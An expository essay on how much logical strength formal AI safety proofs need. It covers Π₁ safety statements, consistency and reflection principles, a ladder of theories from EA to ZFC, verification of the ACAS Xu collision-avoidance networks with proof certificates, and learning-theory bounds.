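# How Much Logical Strength Formal Safety Guarantees for AI Require

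## What a safety theorem says, and how theories are ranked by strength

A formal safety guarantee is a theorem about a computer system. It consists of a precise claim, usually that the system never does a particular thing, and a proof that a computer can check line by line. Engineers have proved such theorems about a compiler and an operating system kernel. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed extending the method to AI systems, under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

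Every proof takes place in some theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers with induction. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, covers nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no such theory can prove or disprove every statement about the whole numbers, provided it is consistent (free of contradiction) and includes basic arithmetic. Some true claims therefore need stronger axioms than others, and a claim about a program could be one of them. A theory's logical strength is how much it can prove compared with other theories, and a safety guarantee might need a stronger theory than the one in use. Stronger axioms also require more trust, because anyone who relies on a guarantee relies on the axioms behind it.

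### Safety as a claim about every run

To turn "this program never misbehaves" into mathematics, one first fixes a specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write Viol(P, x, s) for the relation that holds when program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the specification. The limit on steps makes the relation decidable: a computer runs P for s steps and looks. The safety of P is then the statement

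∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

or in words: for every input x and every number of steps s, no violation has occurred. Both letters stand for whole numbers, since an input is a finite string of symbols and a single number can encode it. For a program that keeps reading new inputs, x encodes everything it has read so far.

Logicians call a claim of this shape a Π₁ statement. It means that every number passes a check a computer can carry out. One failed check refutes it, but no finite list of passed checks establishes it, and so testing alone never yields a guarantee. A proof can, because a proof does not go through the cases one at a time. Take this controller for a valve:

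```
1  valve := 0
2  repeat forever:
3      read button
4      if button = 1 and valve < 100 then valve := valve + 10
5      if button = 0 then valve := 0
```

The variable holds the opening of the valve in percent, and the specification forbids any value above 100. The usual proof uses an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes a violation. Here the property "valve is a multiple of 10 and is at most 100" works. The weaker property "valve is at most 100" fails because it allows the value 95, which line 4 would raise to 105, even though the program never reaches 95.

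- At the start, valve is 0, which is a multiple of 10 and at most 100.
- Line 4 changes the value only when it is below 100. A multiple of 10 below 100 is at most 90, so the new value is again a multiple of 10 and at most 100. Line 5 sets the value to 0, and line 3 leaves it alone.
- A value that is at most 100 is not above 100.

The property holds throughout every run, whatever anyone does with the button, by induction on the number of steps. The hard part was finding the invariant. A computer can check the property at each state, and even the weakest theory in the table below has enough induction for properties of this kind.

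Other guarantees have other logical forms, and the form matters a good deal. The negation of a Π₁ statement is a Σ₁ statement, which says that some number passes a computable check. "Some input crashes this program" has this form, and finding one crashing input proves it.

A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that the check succeeds". Examples are "this program eventually answers every request" and the twin prime conjecture (beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2). No finite run can refute a statement like the first, because a program that has not answered yet may still answer later. Adding a deadline, as in "this program answers every request within 1,000 steps", makes it a Π₁ statement again.

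A Π¹₁ statement begins with "for every set of whole numbers", or equivalently "for every infinite sequence of whole numbers", and then quantifies only over numbers. Suppose an imagined adversary, called the scheduler, makes some of a program's choices, each of which can be any whole number. "The program halts whatever infinite sequence of choices the scheduler makes" is a Π¹₁ statement. So is the claim that a given ordering has no infinite descending chain.

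### One method for all programs, and one proof for one program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether it ever halts. The same limit applies to deciding whether a program is safe. Kang and Kim's version of the argument takes an unsafe program Q and constructs, for any machine e, a program that first simulates e and then, if the simulation halts, behaves like Q. Provided that the simulation causes no violation itself and does not prevent Q from causing one afterwards, the combined program is unsafe exactly when e halts. A procedure that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. Kang and Kim also prove that if a model proposes inputs to test and a computable rule decides when to stop, the search will miss the violations in infinitely many unsafe programs, however well trained the model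 is.

Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It does not show, as people sometimes think, that no software can be proved safe. The valve controller has a short safety proof, just as mathematicians can prove particular theorems even though provability in general is undecidable. But undecidability does mean that a search for a proof is not guaranteed to end. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

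Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could check every state it can reach. With billions of bits, nobody can do this, so the defender still needs an argument that covers the reachable states without listing them.

### When a proved safety statement is true

Suppose a theory T proves that P is safe. If the safety claim is a Π₁ statement, the consistency of T is enough to conclude that P is safe, and the argument takes only a few lines.

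If T is consistent and proves ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), then that safety statement is true. Suppose it were false. Then Viol(P, x₀, s₀) would be true for some particular numbers x₀ and s₀. A finite computation would verify this, and any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce a finite computation step by step, so T would prove Viol(P, x₀, s₀). But T also proves ¬Viol(P, x₀, s₀), as an instance of its theorem about all x and s, so T would be inconsistent.

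The argument above does not require T's axioms about infinite sets to be true, or even to describe anything. For example, it applies to the theory formed by adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC. This theory is consistent if ZFC is, so it proves no false Π₁ statements unless ZFC itself is inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* remarks that a proof in this theory would hardly persuade anyone, which is right for most statements but too harsh for Π₁ statements.

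A consistent theory can prove false Π₂ statements, and the odd theory is an example. Consider a program that searches through all proofs in ZFC and halts when it finds a contradiction. The odd theory proves that this program halts, but if ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever. The earlier argument fails here because a counterexample to "the program always answers" is an input on which it never answers, and "never answers" is itself a Π₁ statement, which T may be unable to prove. To trust a Π₂ theorem, one needs to know that T proves no false Σ₁ statements, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

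The consistency of T is also a Π₁ statement, namely that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, states that no consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic proves its own consistency. A stronger theory may well prove the weaker one consistent, but then the reader has to trust the stronger theory, and proving that theory consistent requires yet another theory to trust.

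Kang and Kim argue that safety proofs are still worthwhile because they replace a separate unproved Π₁ claim for each program with the single claim that T is consistent, and logicians have studied the usual theories for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) gives a result from David Hilbert's school that makes this precise. If a weak theory F proves that T is consistent, then F proves every Π₁ theorem of T. Adding the axiom "T is consistent" to F is therefore enough to prove every safety theorem of T.

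Kang and Kim list four conditions for a safety proof to carry over to a deployed system. The program that checked the proof must be sound, the theory T must be consistent, the formal specification must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the real machine. Only the consistency of T concerns the strength of axioms.

A reflection principle expresses general trust in a theory T as the axiom scheme "whatever T proves is true". The local version has an axiom for each sentence φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". The uniform version covers formulas with a variable, and its axioms have the form "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, so a consistent T cannot prove its own reflection principle in either version.

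One can also limit the scheme to a class of statements, and these classes correspond to the forms above. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) restates the result that reflection for Π₁ statements is equivalent to consistency. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) states that uniform reflection for Π₂ statements is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σ₁ statements. Accepting a proof of "this program never does X" is a weaker commitment than accepting a proof of "this program always finishes".

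### The ladder of theories

Gödel's second theorem is also the main tool for ranking theories. One theory has greater consistency strength than another if it proves the other consistent. Two theories are equiconsistent if a weak base theory can derive the consistency of either from that of the other. The table lists theories from weak to strong. Its last column gives each theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, a measure explained later.

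| Theory | What it assumes | Something it proves that the rung below does not | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary arithmetic (EA) | Addition, multiplication and powers; induction for properties that involve only bounded searches | (Lowest rung) The valve never opens beyond 100 percent | – |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | All functions computable with loops whose number of passes is fixed on entry; induction for computable checks of this kind | EA is consistent | ω^ω |
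| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Induction for every property definable in arithmetic | A program for the Ackermann function halts on every input | ε₀ |
| ACA₀ | Sets of numbers; every arithmetically definable set exists | Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound | ε₀ |
| ATR₀ | One may repeat arithmetical definitions along any countable well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one is isomorphic to the other or to an initial part of it | Γ₀ |
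| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Every set definable by a Π¹₁ formula exists | Every closed set of reals is a countable set plus a closed set without isolated points | ψ₀(Ω_ω) |
| Full second-order arithmetic | Every set of numbers definable in the language exists | Π¹₁-CA₀ is consistent | No explicit notation |
| ZFC | Sets of every kind, including the set of all subsets of any set | Full second-order arithmetic is consistent | Not known |
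| ZFC∞ | ZFC and, for each n, the existence of n strongly inaccessible cardinals (very large infinite sizes) | ZFC is consistent | Not known |

The Ackermann function in the third row is a simple recursive function that grows faster than anything PRA can prove to terminate. It has two arguments, and its definition fits in three equations:

A(0, x) = x + 1,
A(i + 1, 0) = A(i, 1),
A(i + 1, x + 1) = A(i, A(i + 1, x)).

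The theories from ACA₀ up to full second-order arithmetic have variables for whole numbers and for sets of whole numbers. They can treat a real number as a sequence of fractions that converges quickly (the nth fraction differs from all later ones by at most 2⁻ⁿ), because a set of whole numbers can encode such a sequence. Sets can also encode continuous functions. As Bresolin and Mamino point out, the language can describe particular functions on the real numbers but cannot quantify over all such functions.

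ZFC goes beyond second-order arithmetic largely by allowing arbitrary sets of subsets. *Notes on the equiconsistency of ZFC without the Power Set axiom* (2025) proves that ZFC without its power set axiom has the same consistency strength as second-order arithmetic. ZFC∞ is on the list because the proof assistant Lean has that strength.

Reflection principles, by which one endorses a theory one already accepts, generate much of the lower part of the ladder. According to *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019), repeatedly applying a rule of Π₂ reflection to EA yields PRA. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) recounts Daniel Leivant's result that steps from PRA towards PA, which allow induction for increasingly complex formulas, also correspond to restricted reflection principles over PRA.

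Theories in general can't all be ranked as neatly as those in the table. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, recalls that some pairs of theories are incomparable in consistency strength, and that there are infinite sequences of consistent theories, each weaker than the one before. Yet the theories mathematicians actually use can be ranked in order of strength, even when they come from unrelated fields or contradict one another. Nobody has proved this, because "natural theory" has no definition. Walsh attributes the known exceptions to self-reference and other logical tricks. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, disagrees and builds exceptions from cautious ways of listing the axioms of set theory, which he argues are natural.

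Pakhomov and Lazar (2026), in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength*, took a more modest approach. They defined a family of theories that starts at ACA₀ and extends beyond ATR₀, each obtained by applying reflection and related operations to ACA₀, and proved that consistency strength well-orders the family. They leave open whether the family contains every natural theory in that range, but the theories in the table are ordered by consistency strength whether or not it does.

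### Ordinals as a measure of strength

An ordinal measures the length of a well-ordered process, one in which every descent ends after finitely many steps. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω², ω^ω and so on. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Programmers use ordinals to prove that a loop must stop, by showing that each pass through it lowers some ordinal.

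In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen used ε₀ to prove PA consistent. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof and gave a computable procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA proved a contradiction, the procedure would run forever and produce an infinite descent below ε₀, which is impossible. Apart from the principle that such descents end, Gentzen's argument needs only elementary means. No smaller ordinal would suffice, because PA proves the corresponding induction principle for each ordinal below ε₀, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove the principle for ε₀ itself.

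In Walsh's account, a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is most commonly defined as the supremum of the lengths of the primitive recursive well-orderings that the theory can prove to be well-ordered. This definition applies only to theories that can express well-ordering, so logicians use related definitions for arithmetic without set variables. A theory works with descriptions of ordinals, however, and Georg Kreisel showed that with a sufficiently contrived description, even induction along ω proves the consistency of any reasonable theory. The measure works for the standard descriptions, but nobody can define what makes them standard.

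With that caveat, ordinals can show that a theory is too weak to prove a given theorem. *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (2024) uses them to show that Hilbert's basis theorem, a standard result in algebra, is unprovable in subsystems of second-order arithmetic whose ordinal is ω^ω. The method becomes very hard for stronger theories. *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (Towsner, 2024) analyses full second-order arithmetic, but so far only "qualitatively", proving that suitable ordinal bounds exist without calculating them.

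### Conservativity and reverse mathematics

A proof that uses strong axioms does not always need them. If theory S extends theory T, S is conservative over T for a class of statements when T already proves every statement in that class that S proves. Harvey Friedman showed in 1976 that ACA₀ is conservative over PA for all statements about whole numbers. ACA₀ proves the least upper bound principle, which PA cannot express, but any statement about whole numbers that ACA₀ proves using this principle also has a proof in PA. That is why the two theories have the same ordinal, ε₀.

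Reverse mathematics, which Friedman started in the 1970s, studies which axioms a given theorem needs. The method begins with a weak base theory called RCA₀, in which, roughly speaking, only computable sets need to exist. One proves the theorem from some additional axiom and then, in reverse, derives the axiom from the theorem. If both proofs succeed over RCA₀, the axiom is necessary as well as sufficient. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, is equivalent in this sense to the defining axiom of ACA₀.

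Most classical theorems that logicians have examined are either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent to one of four stronger systems, according to *Approximation of hyperarithmetic analysis by ω-model reflection* (2024). Those systems are ACA₀, ATR₀, Π¹₁-CA₀ and WKL₀, a theory that lies between RCA₀ and ACA₀. One exception is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, a result about unavoidable patterns in colourings, which is neither provable in RCA₀ nor equivalent to any of the other four.

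WKL₀ adds to RCA₀ the axiom that every infinite tree of binary sequences has an infinite path, though a computer cannot in general find that path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) lists theorems equivalent to this axiom, including Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Peano's theorem that certain differential equations have solutions. An engineer might use such theorems to reason about a physical system under computer control. WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π₂ statements, and so for Π₁ statements too. Wilfried Sieg gave a primitive recursive procedure that converts a WKL₀ proof of a Π₂ statement into a PRA proof. So if a safety proof uses real analysis of this kind to conclude that a program never does X, that conclusion also has a proof in PRA, though it may be much longer.

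## Verifying a trained network: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It measures a nearby aircraft's position and motion and advises its own aircraft to turn or stay on course. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and no set of simulations covers them all.

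Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier for such networks. It either proves a property for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks as a test case. The proofs need no more than elementary arithmetic (EA), the lowest rung of the ladder, but finding them took days of computing.

Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 neurons in all, and five outputs. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system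 gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Each one fixes a region of inputs and says what the scores must satisfy there. These five give an idea of the range:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days | 1,522,384 |
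| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

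The violation was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Proving this would also require a model of how aircraft move when they follow the advice.

### From a network to linear inequalities

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with two hidden neurons that is small enough to solve by hand. The inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The network computes

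b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂), y = f₂.

The claim is that the output y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A verifier assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. All the constraints are linear except the two ReLU equations. In each of those, the neuron is either active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Once the verifier has picked a case for each neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain.

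| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inequalities | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Either | x₁ ≥ 2, −x₂ ≥ −1, x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 1 |
| Active | Inactive | y ≥ 0.25, −y ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0.25 |
| Active | Active | 2x₁ ≥ 4, −2x₂ ≥ −2, 2x₂ − 2x₁ ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 2 |

Every case ends in a contradiction, so no input violates the claim. A person might notice sooner that b₂ is never positive, so y is always 0, but the method doesn't require that insight.

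With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then repairing them. It splits on a neuron, considering its two cases separately, only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the rest.

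The property covers all real inputs in a region, while a Π₁ statement can quantify only over whole numbers. This difference does not matter here because the weights are rational. Each case is therefore a linear system with rational coefficients, and such a system has a rational solution if it has any solution. So the property is equivalent to the claim that no rational input in the region violates it, and whole numbers can encode rational numbers.

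The question is decidable, unlike the safety of programs in general, because a computer can check the finitely many cases. If the network is safe, the record of that search is a finite calculation with fractions, and each contradiction follows from the rules for adding and multiplying inequalities. EA therefore proves every true claim of this kind. Even Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, can carry out the calculation.

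### Why the search can take so long

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a network can violate a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, an input that violates the property is such a proof. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it.

For the second part, they translated 3-SAT into networks. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not q" is 1 − q, and the sum of these clause expressions over n clauses equals n exactly when all the clauses hold.

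The inputs must also stay at or near 0 and 1, but the construction Katz and colleagues give for this does not work as printed. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires a result between 0 and ε, but x = ½ gives 0 and passes. The theorem still holds, because a different constraint works. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

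### Certificates for a verdict of "safe"

Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the input the verifier found. A "safe" verdict is harder to confirm, and verifiers have bugs like other programs. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected its equations if necessary, but Katz and colleagues said that this did not guarantee sound answers.

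The remedy is a certificate, a finite object whose checking establishes one particular claim. Write the inequalities of a single case as Ax ≤ b, and suppose the verifier reports that g·x ≤ β follows from them. Its certificate is a list λ of multipliers, one for each inequality. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what a checker has to confirm, in exact fractions:

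- λ ≥ 0, so that no inequality changes direction;
- λᵀA = gᵀ, so that the weighted sum of the left sides is g·x;
- λᵀb ≤ β, so that the weighted sum of the right sides is at most β.

To show that a case has no solution, one takes g = 0 and β = −1, so the combination becomes 0 ≤ −1. In the last row of the hand example, the multipliers are 2, 2 and 1, up to scale. Farkas' lemma, a 1902 theorem, states that such multipliers exist whenever a linear system has no solution. Users do not have to rely on that direction, which only guarantees that a certificate exists for the verifier to find. The converse, that such multipliers rule out a solution, follows from one line of addition.

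Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce certificates. Each certificate is a tree that follows the case splits, and every branch ends with a reason for the contradiction, usually a list of multipliers. On ACAS Xu, producing certificates slowed the verifier by 5.7% on average, and checking a certificate usually took much less time than the original search.

The checker is also a program and could be wrong. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) develop a checker in Imandra, a system for both writing programs and proving theorems about them. The later paper proves the easy direction of a version of Farkas' lemma and uses it to prove that no violating input exists when the checker accepts. This theorem covers every network and every certificate,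 so it is a Π₁ statement too, and induction over finite lists and trees is enough to prove it. Users then need to trust only the small checker and Imandra, not the verifier.

Proof certificates are still not standard. The annual competition for network verifiers, VNN-COMP, penalises a wrong "safe" verdict only if someone produces a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Their results show why proofs matter. On one set of 200 image-classification problems, the tool NNV reported 190 as safe, while α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner, reported violations in 29, so their verdicts conflict on at least 19 problems. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, yet NNV took first place on that set under the main scoring rule and received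 no penalty.

### Larger networks and real hardware

In 2025 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. These included the one in the table's fourth row, on which Reluplex had timed out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. The runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, though who or what wrote a verifier would not matter if its results came with a certificate.

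Parameter counts overstate what verification can do, though. Most of the image problems only require checking whether small changes to one given picture can change the network's answer. One set of problems concerns two image classifiers built as vision transformers, a design close to that of today's language models. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of their test images correctly. The problems allow each colour value to change by 1/255. Other sets include larger networks with transformer parts, but only four or five of their input values vary. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, and it is hard to say what property such a proof should establish.

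Rounding causes a second problem, separate from errors inside the verifier. Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point, so a correct certificate for the real-number network may not hold for the deployed one. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jia and Rinard, who exploited numerical error to break networks that verifiers had declared robust. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. To account for such errors, the 2026 rules award points for a counterexample whose output misses the violation by up to 0.0001, but do not let it overturn another tool's "safe" verdict.

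TorchLean addresses the problem by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean. The same definition can then run over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, and Lean can check certificates from outside tools against it. The proof doesn't cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors, so users have to trust that code.

A stronger theory would not help here. Five 32-bit inputs allow at most 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so the claim about the floating-point network is also finite, and EA can prove or refute it. The hard part is specifying exactly what the hardware does, which is one of Kang and Kim's conditions for a proof to carry over to a deployed system.

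### Sigmoid, softmax and Tarski's problem

Many networks replace ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), which cannot be split into linear cases. Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is decidable, and asked whether it remains decidable with the exponential function added. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that verifying networks with sigmoid and similar functions is decidable if and only if Tarski's extended theory is. They described Tarski's question as still open.

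Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds. The conjecture states that, for any n numbers that are linearly independent over the rational numbers, at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so it falls under the same theory. Verification can ignore softmax in a classifier's last layer because it preserves the order of the scores. Transformers also use it inside every attention layer, and there the verification has to include it.

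The open problem matters less for engineering than it might seem. Suppose the output of a sigmoid network stays below a limit, with some margin, for all inputs in a closed and bounded region. One can divide the region into small boxes and compute an upper bound for the output on each, using fractions. If the boxes are small enough and the bounds precise enough, all the bounds fall below the limit, and the calculation is a proof in weak arithmetic. The method runs forever only if the maximum output equals the limit exactly. *Verisig* (2018) similarly notes that the problem becomes decidable if one relaxes every constraint by a small fixed amount.

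If the answer to Tarski's question were no, any theory that proves only true statements would fail to settle some exact questions about sigmoid networks, however strong its axioms. Neural network verification would then be incomplete, but for bounded regions this would affect only questions with no margin, which safety engineers should not rely on.

### Do stronger axioms make proofs short enough?

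A theorem may have a proof in EA that is too long for anyone to write down. Stronger axioms can shorten proofs, and Gödel announced in 1936 that there is no computable limit to how much. In a modern form of this result, let φ be a sentence that T cannot prove, such as "T is consistent", and let S be T with φ added as an axiom. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length k in S, but its shortest proof in T is longer than f(k).

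For any program P, consider the statement "φ, or P is safe". S proves it in a few lines, because φ is an axiom. Suppose some computable f limited the gain. A computer could then decide whether T proves the statement by searching all proofs in T up to a known length. But T proves the statement exactly when T together with "not φ" proves that P is safe. The search would therefore decide which programs T together with "not φ" proves safe. No procedure can do this for a consistent theory with basic arithmetic, by an argument like Turing's.

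The theorems in this argument are useless to an engineer, since the short proof of "φ, or P is safe" never looks at P. George Boolos gave a more natural example in 1987, in "A Curious Inference". It has five premises, where s means "the next number":

f(n, 1) = s1,
f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x),
f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)),
D(1),
if D(x), then D(sx).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where f is a relative of the Ackermann function. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, x) is an exponential tower of x twos, and f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos. A first-order proof has to work up from D(1) towards D(f(5, 5)) more or less step by step, and Boolos showed that any such proof has more symbols than the value of that tower. In second-order logic, which can quantify over all sets, the proof takes about a page.

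Boolos's example is a better argument for induction than for working in strong theories, though it is sometimes offered as a reason for the latter. Pure first-order logic has no induction axiom. Adding one for D lets us derive D(x) for every x directly from the last two premises. The invariant for the valve controller saves work in the same way, by replacing a step-by-step check with a general claim.

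A less contrived example is ACA₀, which proves the same statements about whole numbers as PA, though some of its proofs are shorter than those in PA by more than any fixed number of exponentials. Mathematicians who work with sets and functions may well benefit from this. It is a good reason to write proofs in a convenient theory, but I know of no network whose safety proof becomes manageable only with stronger axioms.

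 Verifiers work with linear inequalities and case splits, and their proofs grow long because the cases multiply.

No choice of axioms can guarantee a reasonably short safety proof for every safe ReLU network unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. A computer can check a proof in ZFC, or in any of the usual theories, in time proportional to a modest power of the proof's length. If some consistent theory of this kind had such proofs for all safe networks, deciding whether a network is safe would be in NP. Deciding whether a network is unsafe is NP-complete, so NP would then equal coNP.

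Better methods within weak arithmetic can still make particular proofs much shorter. One example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. Written as a list of clauses, it can be turned into a ReLU network by the translation from 3-SAT. Resolution, the rule behind most SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to refute the clauses, while the cutting-plane method, which adds inequalities and rounds fractions, needs only polynomially many. The verifier α,β-CROWN now uses cutting planes, along with tighter bounds and graphics processors, and ACAS Xu problems that once took hours or days now take at most two minutes.

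## A learning guarantee that set theory cannot settle

The ACAS Xu proofs concern a finished network, while learning theory guarantees before training that, with enough examples, a learner will probably arrive at a rule that is nearly right. The most basic guarantee of this kind needs only elementary arithmetic. In 2017, however, five researchers described a learning task for which ZFC can neither prove nor refute that a successful learner exists.

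### The bound for finitely many hypotheses

Let H be a finite set of hypotheses, each of which labels every possible input "yes" or "no", and suppose that one of them is always right. Inputs arrive independently from an unknown probability distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new input. The learner receives m correctly labelled examples and returns any hypothesis in H that agrees with all of them. If

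m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned hypothesis has an error of at most ε. The proof is short:

- A hypothesis with an error above ε agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
- There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
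- The condition on m makes this at most δ.

Suppose the rule has 32 adjustable bits, so that |H| = 2³², and take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Then ln|H| is about 22.18 and ln(1/δ) about 6.91, and dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 2,909 examples.

The proof uses probabilities and logarithms, but counting can replace both. Let the probabilities be fractions with a common denominator q, and picture an urn of q balls, each marked with an input. There are qᵐ equally likely sequences of m draws. A hypothesis with an error above 1% is right on fewer than 0.99q balls, so it agrees with all the labels in fewer than (0.99q)ᵐ sequences. The guarantee then follows from

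1000 · 2³² · 99²⁹⁰⁹ ≤ 100²⁹⁰⁹,

which a computer can check by multiplying whole numbers. (The corresponding inequality already holds for 2,895 examples, because the formula with logarithms is slightly wasteful.) The general counting theorem, for all q, m and H, is a Π₁ statement. Elementary arithmetic (EA) proves it, since it has powers and enough induction for finite counts. An infinite supply of possible inputs changes nothing, because all that matters about an input is which hypotheses mislabel it, and a finite H allows only finitely many combinations.

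The bound's practical limits come from its assumptions and the number of examples it requires, not from axioms. It assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, and that H contains a perfect hypothesis. Without the second assumption, one can still require every hypothesis's error on the examples to be within ε of its true error, but the number of examples then grows with 1/ε², to about 149,000 in the case above. The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) points out that the number also grows in proportion to the number of parameters and their precision. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, even the first formula requires more than a trillion examples. Whether training finds a good hypothesis is a separate question about convergence.

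### Infinite classes and measurability

If the parameters are real numbers, H is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. Learning theorists instead use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above a threshold" have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no".

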